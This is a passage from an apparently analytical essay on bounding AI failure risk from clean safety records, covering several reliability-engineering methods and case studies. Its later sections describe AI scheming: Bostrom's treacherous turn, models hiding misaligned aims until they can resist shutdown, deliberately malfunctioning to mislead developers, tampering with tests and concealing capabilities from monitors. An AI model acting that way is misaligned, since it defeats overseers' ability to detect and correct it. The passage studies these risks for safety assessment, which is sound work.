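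Butler and Finelli showed how much a risk estimate can depend on whether failures are independent. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output, so that the system fails only if at least two versions are wrong at once. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the risk of system failure over an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, that risk could be anything from zero to about 1%.

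Testing rarely settles whether two versions of a program fail independently. If they failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see it. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and claim a reliability hundreds of times too high. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same doubt about independence applies when a company uses one AI model to monitor another, especially if both learned from similar data.

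*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. The standard also acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### The least favourable prior

An assessor usually knows something about a system before it runs, but not enough to give a probability to every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference handles this by having the assessor state only the beliefs that the evidence justifies. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that least supports the claim of safety.

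Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe the basic case. The assessor has a confidence $\theta$ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal $\epsilon$, and wants to show that it is below a less demanding limit $b$. The worst prior makes the good case as bad as possible and the bad case as hard to detect as possible. It puts the probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and all the rest just above $b$. After $n$ clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is below $b$ is then at least

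$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

An AI agent might have a goal of at most one failure in 100,000 tasks and a limit of one in 10,000. By the rule of three, 30,000 tasks without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that its failure rate is below the limit. With conservative Bayesian inference, the confidence from the same test depends on how sure someone already was that the agent met the goal. It is 99% for someone who was 90% sure, 94% for someone who was 50% sure, and only 62% for someone who was 10% sure.

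The worst prior depends on the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived the lowest probability that a system will get through its next $m$ trials. Their result has a striking consequence for an assessor who is 50% sure that a system can't fail at all and has no other beliefs. Let $u$ be the chance that the system would have produced its clean record if it *can* fail. The chance that it gets through another period of the same length is

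$$\frac{1 + u^2}{1 + u}.$$

This probability is lowest when $u$ is about 0.41, where it equals 83%. The length of the record does not appear in the formula. If the record were ten times as long, the least favourable failure rate would be ten times lower, and the chance of another failure-free period as long would still be 83%. That is better than the even odds of complete ignorance, but only because of the prior belief. A longer record helps only if it grows faster than the planned use. To reduce the worst-case risk to 0.1%, the record would have to be about 280 times as long as the planned use.

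All these results assume that the failure probability will stay the same. A successor may have a different one, so engineers who replace one system with another need a further argument to apply the old system's record to the new one.

### Failures that come in clusters

So far this section has assumed that trials are independent, but real failures often occur in clusters. Salako and Zhao mention an autonomous car that makes one mistake after another when driving conditions suddenly change, and software whose first failure corrupts its memory and makes the next more likely. With a chatbot, somebody might publish a prompt that defeats its safeguards, and thousands of people might use that prompt the same day.

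In Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), a model of clustering uses two numbers. One is $x$, the overall share of trials that fail. The other is $\lambda$, now the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. If $\lambda$ equals $x$, the trials are independent. The probability of $n$ clean trials is

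$$(1-x)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The next table applies this formula to 300 clean trials.

| Chance that one failure follows another | Chance of 300 clean trials if 1 in 100 fail | 95% upper bound on the failure share |
|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 73% | 8.8% |
| 99% | 96% | 44.5% |
| 100% | 99% | 95% |

In the last row, the first trial determines all the others, so 300 clean trials provide no more evidence than one. Counting models instead of conversations makes the same assumption about the conversations with each model.

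When failures cluster, a long clean record can even be evidence of danger. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails independently on one task in 100,000. The assessor gives the other 1% to the hypothesis that the system fails on either every task or none, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that it fails on every task. Under the first hypothesis, a million tasks should produce about ten failures, and the chance of seeing none is only 0.005%. Under the second, a clean record is almost certain. After a million clean tasks, the odds are therefore more than 200 to 1 in favour of the second hypothesis, whose risk is ten times higher.

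This is why Salako and Zhao warn that testing is sometimes futile, in that good results eventually lower the assessor's confidence. To avoid this, the assessor needs to start with enough justified confidence, for example from some reason to think the system may be free of the fault. They also found cases in which a run with no failures gives less confidence than a run with some, because a few isolated failures would be evidence that failures don't all come at once.

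### Forecasting from near misses

A test result that records only "safe" or "unsafe" omits how likely the model was to fail. Two prompts may both get a refusal, although one would get a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a trillion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used these differences to predict failures that had not yet happened.

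The researchers call the chance that a prompt produces a given harmful behaviour its elicitation probability, $p$. They convert this to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and rank the test prompts by it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, gives a reason to expect the highest scores to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers therefore fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

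For example, suppose the most dangerous prompt in a sample of 100 has an elicitation probability of about two in a billion, so that $-\ln p$ is 20, and the most dangerous in a sample of 1,000 has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so that $-\ln p$ is 10. If the trend follows a straight line, $-\ln p$ halves again with each tenfold increase in sample size. It falls to 5 for 10,000 prompts, which is a probability of 0.7%, and to 2.5 for 100,000, which is 8%. A developer who had never seen a harmful answer would therefore have reason to expect that one of those 100,000 prompts would elicit one about one time in 12.

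To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to elicit instructions for making it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, their forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They mostly measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less compute than measuring the chance of any useful answer.

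They also tested for misaligned actions, such as avoiding shutdown, by giving a model 100,000 sets of background instructions and multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does as an agent.

This is progress on the problem of scale, but the forecasts assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Their longest forecasts also covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, and the ratio between a year of ChatGPT use and a large test is far higher.

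Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast can fail badly on prompts from real users. For user prompts marked as toxic, they measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They point out the forecast assumes that the highest scores stay on the straight line up to the size of the deployment, and that the test set includes the kinds of prompt that turn out to be most dangerous.

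The second assumption fails when the inputs change. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably include no such prompts, but a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred. No forecaster can correct for this if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore proposed changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small group and a large one, used the small group to forecast the worst results in the large one, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error. This cut the squared error on new tasks by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple simulated world with traps. The worst-case risk also fell. But these settings are small and artificial, and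 each new model would need the training again. An attack unlike anything in the training set could still make the forecast wrong.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs, then require a statistical certificate that the system meets the standard. The recommended tool makes small random changes to an input, scores how close the system comes to a wrong answer each time, and fits a bell curve to the scores. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks small enough for exact calculation, its results were within 1% of the exact values. The certificate holds only for the chosen range of inputs and does not cover deliberate attacks. The method also needs the scores to follow a bell curve, and for some kinds of input they don't.

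### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

A developer can often fix or plan for a known problem, so the more worrying question is how likely the next failure is to be of a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a version of an old problem in ecology, that of estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist finds will belong to an undiscovered species.

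Their method works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10%. Each session without such a failure multiplies the money by 1.1, and each session with one cuts it to a tenth. If the true chance is 10% or higher, the bets don't favour the gambler, who then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore evidence, at 95% confidence, that the chance has fallen below 10%. This takes 32 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure, slightly more than the rule of three requires. Unlike with an ordinary confidence bound, the developer can check the total after every session and stop at any time without invalidating the result.

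Li and colleagues tried the full method on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. An AI judge found failures in these sessions, which the researchers sorted into 538 types. As they drew sessions at random from nearly all of this collection, the probability that the next session would contain a new type of failure fell from about 15% to below 10%. It took about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that the probability was below 10%. The same number of sessions with no failures would have given a bound of 0.1%, but these agents kept failing in new ways.

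The method can allow for a change of inputs if the developer knows how much more or less common each kind of task will be. A task that is twice as common in deployment as in testing counts double. But the ratio between the two frequencies must have a known limit, and it has none for a task that users bring and testers never tried. The certificate also covers only the system that the developer tested, so a successor would need its own.

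### Tasks with several steps

Some catastrophes would require an AI agent to complete a long chain of steps. Evaluators often test each step separately, starting the agent from a prepared position. Failure in these tests is reassuring. Google DeepMind researchers tested two early Gemini models on a four-step task related to self-proliferation, and both failed all ten attempts at every step.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, asked how many attempts in deployment such a result could cover. They wanted 97.5% confidence that the agent had no more than a 1% chance of completing the task. If all four steps are equally hard, 40 failures put the chance of success at each step below 8.8%, because $(1 - 0.088)^{40}$ is about 1 in 40. An uninterrupted run through all four steps then has a probability of at most

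$$0.088^4 \approx 6 \times 10^{-5}.$$

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row to finish. Multiplying the probability of such a run by the number of places where it could begin shows that the test covers 169 attempts at individual steps, and a more exact computer calculation raises this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the same test covers ten attempts. An agent that saves its work and resumes the next day is closer to this second case.

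Here, a change of inputs would break the assumption that the agent's chance of success at each step, after any history, is no higher in deployment than in the tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and their test does not check it. The assumption could fail if the agent reached a step in an easier position than the evaluators prepared, learned from its earlier attempts or found a route that skipped a step.

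Multiplying the chances of each step would also give the wrong answer if the steps shared a hidden cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a website with leaked credentials exists, and that both steps of a two-step task succeed if it exists and fail if it doesn't. Multiplying the separate chances gives 1 in 10,000, but the true chance of completing the task is 1 in 100.

### Harm without a ceiling

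All these methods bound how *often* something happens, but the expected harm also depends on how bad it is. At the rule-of-three limit for a trillion clean conversations, a catastrophe that killed everyone would have an expected cost of

$$3 \times 10^{-12} \times 8 \times 10^{9} = 0.024$$

deaths per conversation, or 24 deaths for every thousand conversations. A trillion clean conversations can't exclude a figure that high, even if they were all independent and the next model behaved exactly like the last.

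An AI catastrophe could kill at most the roughly eight billion people now alive, so the harm has an upper limit. If future generations also count, that limit is hard to set. Li and colleagues point out that without a limit, no method based on sampling can bound the expected harm. An event with a probability of $0.01/n$ per trial has a 99% chance of not occurring in $n$ trials. If it would do an amount of harm $H$, it adds $0.01H/n$ to the expected harm of each trial. However large $n$ is, this amount has no upper limit if $H$ has none.

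## When engineers reuse an older system's safety record

Engineers often want to apply a system's clean safety record to a new system, or to the same system in a new setting. For example, a railway that buys a signalling computer would like to count its ten years of trouble-free service elsewhere as evidence that it is safe. This is called a proven-in-use argument, and it is the closest thing in ordinary engineering to inferring a new AI model's safety from its predecessors' record.

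*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) explains when such an argument is sound. Software doesn't wear out, so a fault is present from the first day and does nothing until some input triggers it. If inputs arrive more or less at random, and the faults are rare and independent, failures occur at random at a constant rate, however complicated the program is. An assessor can then apply the rule of three to the hours of service.

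Engineers can reuse an older system's safety record only if the old and new conditions of use are similar and the component stays the same. Schäbe and Braband say that even a bug fix usually makes it a different component. Every failure must also be observable, and someone must record all failures and all hours of use.

The international standard IEC 61508 requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure for the lowest of its four safety levels. By the rule of three, this bounds the dangerous failure rate at 1 in 100,000 per hour. For the top two levels, a European railway standard recommends a million hours, at least two years of experience with different equipment, and detailed records of even minor changes.

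Some regulators accept a looser comparison between old and new systems. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*). French law similarly requires that changes to a railway leave it at least as safe as before.

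### Ariane 5's first flight

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. The unit that measured its position and movement was almost the same as Ariane 4's, particularly in its software. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to one line of reasoning about that software.

Before lift-off, a program in the unit aligned its sensors. The program calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value became too large and the conversion failed. The unit then shut itself down, as its specification required.

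The backup unit could not take over because it ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The failed main unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the rocket's main computer interpreted as flight data, so it swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow, the boosters tore away, and the self-destruct system fired.

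The alignment program served no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets it kept running for a while so that the crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need this. The Inquiry Board presumed that engineers kept the feature because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. If so, the software's clean record on Ariane 4 helped cause the accident.

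Engineers had checked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause one. They protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including horizontal bias, because they wanted to limit the computer's workload and believed these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three variables.

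### What 116 missions could bound

Ariane 4 flew 116 missions between 1988 and 2003, three of which failed. Schäbe and Braband assume that the unit worked correctly on all of them and that the three losses had other causes. This is generous to the people who made the decision, since many of those flights took place after the Ariane 5 accident. Even so, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure per mission is only

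$$1 - 0.05^{1/116} \approx 0.025,$$

or 2.5%. If the unit had really failed once in every 100 missions, it would still have had a 31% chance of completing all 116. At about an hour per mission, the record was also some 2,600 times too short for the lowest level of IEC 61508.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) note in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that the failure probability on Ariane 5 was 100%. This is consistent with the 2.5% bound, which applied to flights like Ariane 4's. By Bayes' rule, even a million clean flights on the old trajectory would have left the odds of failure unchanged, because they would have been just as likely whether or not the software could handle the new trajectory.

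A ground test could have prevented the accident. The Inquiry Board concluded that engineers would have exposed the fault by feeding the unit simulated signals for the Ariane 5 trajectory while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The engineers could predict that trajectory, but an AI developer can't list everything people will ask a new model to do, so it is harder for the developer to know which test to run.

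### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband ask what safety claim its record could have supported on 2 June 1985, the day before the first incident. Eleven machines had entered service since 1982, and they estimate from rough assumptions about usage that these machines had given about 50,000 treatments without an accident.

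The rule of three turns this into an upper bound of 6 accidents per 100,000 treatments. Roughly the next 50,000 treatments produced six accidents, or 12 per 100,000. Bad luck could account for some of the difference, since a true rate equal to the bound would produce six or more accidents about 8% of the time. But people had also changed how they used the machine.

One of the software faults appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators improved with practice, as AI users do, and could not type that fast at first. Early experience with the machine was therefore a poor guide to its safety once operators became skilled.

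The other fault was in a variable that determined whether the software carried out a safety check. The program marked the check as necessary by adding one to the variable, when it should have set it to a fixed value. During ordinary use, the variable occasionally went past its maximum value and returned to zero, and the software skipped the check.

Schäbe and Braband's estimate is favourable to the machine in two ways. They count each treatment as an hour of operation, yet the record still reaches only a sixth of the 300,000 hours that IEC 61508 requires. They also assume that the complaint system worked, so that the 50,000 treatments without a reported accident were all free of accidents.

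### Replacing a system with a better one

Littlewood and colleagues study a more favourable case, in which a new system does the same job as the old one in the same place. For example, a nuclear power station might replace the software that shuts down its reactor in an emergency. The engineers believe the replacement is better and want to know how much weight they can give the old system's record, given that belief.

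The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference and needs two beliefs. The assessor has a confidence $1-\alpha$ that the old system fails on no more than a fraction $p_A$ of demands, and a confidence $c$ that the new system is no worse than the old. Before any tests of the new system, its expected failure probability could be as high as

$$1 - (c - \alpha)(1 - p_A),$$

provided that $c$ is greater than $\alpha$. The two beliefs guarantee a probability of only $c-\alpha$ that the old system is good *and* the new one is no worse. In every other case, the least favourable assumption is that the new system always fails.

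Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The formula gives a worst case of 11%. Nearly all of this comes from doubt about whether the new system is no worse. If the old system were certain never to fail, the result would still be $1-c$, or 10%. So for an untested AI model, even a flawless predecessor can't bring the worst case below the developer's doubt about whether the new model is as safe.

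In the example, 1,000 clean tests of the new system lower the worst case from 11% to 0.104%. But further tests can never lower it below 0.1%, because the assessor hasn't ruled out that the old system fails exactly once in 1,000 demands and that the new one is no better. If the assessor also thinks there is a 50% chance that the old system is free of faults, 10,000 clean tests lower the worst case to about 4 in 100,000.

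Littlewood and colleagues prove that starting with the same beliefs about a new system as about the old one can be too optimistic, even for someone who is certain that the new system is at least as good. This is because making a bad system somewhat better can make its faults harder to detect in testing. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the old system fails once in 100,000 demands and a 10% chance that it fails once in 10. If the same probabilities apply to the new system, 100 tests without a failure practically rule out the bad case, and the expected failure rate drops to about 1 in 97,000. But if the new system fails only once in 100 demands in the bad case, it then has a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests, and the expected failure rate afterwards is about 1 in 2,500, roughly 40 times higher.

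The saving from an old record is modest even when the improvement is certain. In one of their examples, the new system needed 100,000 clean tests to support a failure rate for which a standard calculation with no old record would require 175,000. In a similar example with 90% confidence in the improvement, it needed 100,000 tests where the standard calculation required about 40,000. (The standard figures are for a bound at 99% confidence and the others for an expected value, so the comparison is only approximate.)

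### Releasing a system in stages

A developer who can't prove that a system is safe over its whole life can start with a small deployment and expand it as evidence accumulates. Bishop and colleagues calculate how fast the deployment can grow. They too use conservative Bayesian inference, starting from some confidence that the system has no fault capable of causing an accident. The table shows how much initial confidence is needed to extend a clean record into the future.

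| Future use, as a multiple of past use | Initial confidence needed for a 95% chance of no accident | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% |

With 92% initial confidence, one year of clean operation by a fixed number of vehicles therefore supports five more. If the fleet is growing, the same amount of future use is over sooner. When vehicles join at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time, so the period $t_h$ covered by a clean record of length $t$ satisfies

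$$(t + t_h)^2 = 6t^2,$$

which gives $t_h \approx 1.45t$. One year then supports only about another year and a half. If use doubled every year, accumulated use would eventually double every year too, and the period covered would stay at about 2.6 years however long the record became.

Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend expanding gradually. In one example, a company tests five vehicles for two years. If it then adds ten a month, the period covered drops to 10 months. If it adds only three a month for the first year of production, the period never falls below 15.4 months.

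Their method assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. They think this is realistic for a truck in a mine or a crane in a factory, but not for consumer cars that receive frequent upgrades. A single accident also invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system has a fault.

Staged release suits cars because a small fleet can hurt only a few people. It can limit many kinds of AI misuse in the same way. It offers less protection against loss of control, which could begin inside the developer's company.

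### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the area of AI in which people have counted exposure most carefully. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe. At 95% confidence, the rule of three gives

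$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years, according to Strigini (2021).

Prior evidence can shorten or lengthen the test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, found that someone already 90% sure that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles of road testing, while someone only 10% sure would need 476 million.

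By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and simulated over 10 billion, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). If one unchanging system had driven all the road miles without a death, that record would have put an upper bound on its death rate of about 14 times the human rate. In August 2026, *CUBICS*, which proposes estimating failure rates separately for different driving situations, still called it impractical to demonstrate safety against rare catastrophes by mileage alone.

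A large commercial fleet could cover that distance, however. Ten thousand cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would reach 275 million miles in under seven months. But the software is unlikely to stay the same for that long. If the company released a new version every six weeks, each would drive about 58 million miles, enough to bound its death rate at nearly five times the human rate. Combining the versions gives a much lower bound, but this requires assuming that the updates didn't make the cars more dangerous.

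The 2020 paper by Zhao, Salako and colleagues treats thorough retraining of a component, or a move to another country, as a change that may give a self-driving car a new accident rate. For smaller updates, it suggests that a constant rate might be a fair approximation, because many cars have a simpler safety system that can, for example, stop the car. This system may stay the same while the driving software improves. A constant rate could also be a fair approximation when an AI company puts a new model behind its existing filters and monitors.

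But the safety system's record depends partly on the driving software, because new software makes different mistakes. Better software can even weaken a human safeguard. According to the 2019 paper, a test driver who trusts the car more may be less aware of the traffic and slower to take over. The same concern applies to someone supervising an AI agent that rarely goes wrong.

Falling numbers of takeovers by human drivers are therefore poor evidence of safety. Zhao, Robu and colleagues analysed 51 months of Waymo's takeover data and consider it useful for planning tests. They warn that treating it as a measure of safety could encourage companies to improve the number instead of the car, and a company could do that by telling its drivers to take over less often.

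### What a failure log leaves out

Even a complete count of failures may be too crude if it doesn't distinguish between types of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. The paper compares assessors who know which type of failure occurred with assessors who know only that the monitor failed.

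The missing detail about the type of failure matters only once a failure has occurred. Suppose a good monitor makes one mistake in a million decisions and misses a danger once in a billion, while a bad monitor makes one mistake in 100,000 and half of its mistakes are missed dangers. A log entry that records only "failure" is then 10-to-1 evidence that the monitor is the bad one, while an entry that records a missed danger is 5,000-to-1 evidence.

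Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor with the cruder log can be dangerously optimistic even when using it conservatively. In their least favourable case, the assessor knows the type of failure and can't rule out that a good monitor would almost never fail that way. A single failure then reduces the assessor's confidence to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. An assessor who can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure eventually recovers confidence.

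Recording the type of failure takes a lot of work. The company has to log each decision with the software version, the sensor data and the driving conditions, and then work out what the right decision was. When the monitor intervenes, the company also has to work out what would have happened if it hadn't, because a safe stop doesn't prove that the car needed to stop. AI companies have the same problem with blocked requests. A filter may have prevented an attack or blocked a chemistry student's harmless question, and a count of blocked requests doesn't distinguish between the two.

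### Which conditions an AI model could meet

Recording use is the requirement AI companies can most easily meet. They already count prompts and tokens, and for models on their own servers they could log which model version and safeguards applied to each prompt. They are much less able to record failures, because the harm often happens elsewhere.

A successor model clearly fails the requirement that the component stay the same, since if a bug fix makes a different component, so does a new set of weights. A company could meet the requirement for one model by leaving it and its safeguards unchanged for years, perhaps for a hospital that uses it only to summarise notes. That record might give a useful bound on errors in that job, but it wouldn't apply to the company's next model.

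The assumption that faults are triggered at random is also doubtful for AI. Attackers search for inputs that make a model fail, and a model that behaved well for strategic reasons could choose when to start misbehaving. A rocket's sensor unit, by contrast, had no influence over the trajectory it was on.

General-purpose models have no fixed conditions of use, but a developer could define some. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted every critical device to come with a statement of its operating limits, which would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. A similar statement for an AI model could list the tasks, tools and permissions covered by its record, and how long the model had worked without supervision. If a company then gave a chatbot's successor access to people's email and let it run for days, the statement would show that the old record didn't cover this use and that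 the company needed new evidence.

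## Arguments that a more capable model may break the pattern

A statement of operating limits would show when a company was putting a new model to a new use, but not whether the model had changed. A successor may have abilities and permissions that its predecessors lacked, and it may have different aims or pursue its aims differently. Each of these is a distribution shift that can make a good record misleading for a different reason.

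### Abilities, permissions and motives

A model can have a clean record because it is incompetent. Suppose people often asked an old model to help them break into computers, and it usually agreed but wrote code that didn't work. A successor that was just as willing but wrote working code would do harm from the first day. Developers can test for new abilities before release, but a model that fails a test may still have the ability. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) points out that a test result is a lower limit on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to make it perform better.

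A model's permissions can change while the model stays the same. Suppose a model drafts a company's payments, and a clerk catches 99 of every 100 bad ones. If the company then lets the same model pay suppliers directly, a hundred times as many bad payments will go through. This shift is the easiest to notice, since somebody has to grant the permission.

Developers have to infer a model's motives mostly from its behaviour, which is poor evidence if the model has a reason to hide them. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, notes in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers can often trace lying and cheating in current models to something in their training, such as rewards for passing coding tests. A successor with more training of this kind might learn to tamper with the tests, even if its predecessor had always tried to solve the problem.

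### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a world in which driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. Engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, and people conclude from the data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in isolation. Its behavior keeps improving as they make it more intelligent, so they release it, with disastrous results.

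A weak AI whose aims conflict with its developers' has good reason to cooperate, because they can still switch it off. Once it is strong enough to resist them, it no longer has that reason, and it may stop cooperating even if its aims have not changed. Bostrom calls this change in behavior a treacherous turn.

The turn can also happen without any early deceit, simply because the AI becomes more capable. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, and the more capable it becomes, the better it pleases the sponsor. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably.

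Even a failure that developers find and fix might mislead them. Bostrom suggests that an AI might accept being shut down if it expected its developers to build another with similar goals. It might even malfunction deliberately, in a way that gave them false confidence in the next design.

The philosopher John Danaher objects that this reasoning proves too much. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) compares it to some theologians' answer to the problem of evil. They say that God may have reasons humans can't grasp for allowing suffering, so suffering that looks pointless is no evidence against God. Bostrom's argument similarly implies that an AI's good behaviour is no evidence of good aims. If that is right, Danaher argues, we should worry that IBM's quiz-playing program Watson was already concealing bad aims until it could act on them. He concludes that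 Bostrom's idea needs revising if this worry is absurd, and that people should be shutting down AI research altogether if it isn't.

A middle position is that the value of good behaviour as evidence depends on how well the system could fake it. Nobody had reason to think that Watson, for example, could plan a long deception.

### How much good behaviour proves

Like any clean record, a period of good behaviour multiplies the odds of danger, here the odds that a model is biding its time, by the likelihood ratio

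$$L = \frac{P(\text{good behaviour} \mid \text{biding its time})}{P(\text{good behaviour} \mid \text{safe})}.$$

If both kinds of model would behave alike, $L$ is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a model was biding its time should still think so after a trillion good conversations.

A poor deceiver, though, would sometimes give itself away. Suppose it does something revealing in a fraction $r$ of its tasks, and people notice a fraction $d$ of these slips. If the slips are independent, and a safe model never does anything that looks like one, then after $n$ tasks without a noticed slip

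$$L = (1 - rd)^n \approx e^{-nrd}.$$

The table shows the effect of a million clean tasks when people notice one slip in ten.

| How often a deceptive model slips | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is deceptive, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.37 | 3.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.90 | 9.1% |
| Never | 1 | 10% |

A clean record can therefore practically rule out a careless deceptive model but leave a careful one almost as likely as before. Better monitoring helps as much as a longer record because $d$ and $n$ have the same effect in the formula, but neither helps against a model that never slips.

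Using weaker models' records to judge a successor introduces another unknown, which is when hidden aims develop. Weaker models would probably have concealed a hidden aim badly, so their good behaviour is stronger evidence about their own aims. It is evidence about the successor's only if hidden aims, where they develop at all, tend to develop early. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a line of models will develop hidden aims at some point. Let $q$ be the chance that, if this happens, it happens only once the models can conceal such aims perfectly. People would have caught the weaker models if the aims had developed early, so the weaker models' record would be clean only if the aims develop late. The likelihood ratio for a clean record, comparing lines that develop hidden aims with lines that never do, is therefore $q$.

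A clean record lowers the chance of hidden aims from 10% to 2.2% if $q$ is 20%, but only to 9.1% if $q$ is 90%. Watching the weaker models for longer can't lower either figure further, because people would already have caught any aims that developed early.

In fact the record is not clean. Barak reports that research by OpenAI and others has observed some tendency in models to pursue goals covertly, which is evidence that at least some poor deceivers appear before good ones. Developers then train the models to stop. If the behaviour disappears, either the training removed the aim or the model learned to hide it. Suppose such training removes the aim 70% of the time, leaves it visible 20% of the time and merely hides it 10% of the time. When no sign of it remains, the chance that the model is hiding it is

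$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.7} = 12.5\%,$$

even though the measured rate of bad behaviour is zero. One of Barak's coauthors on that research, replying to Barak's review, expects the measured rate to fall to zero in this way and to look like progress. Collman and colleagues add that researchers who detected a worrying behaviour have sometimes also found the model trying to conceal it. They think the window in which people can detect a dangerous capability may be narrow, and that there may be no window at all.

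### The first critical try

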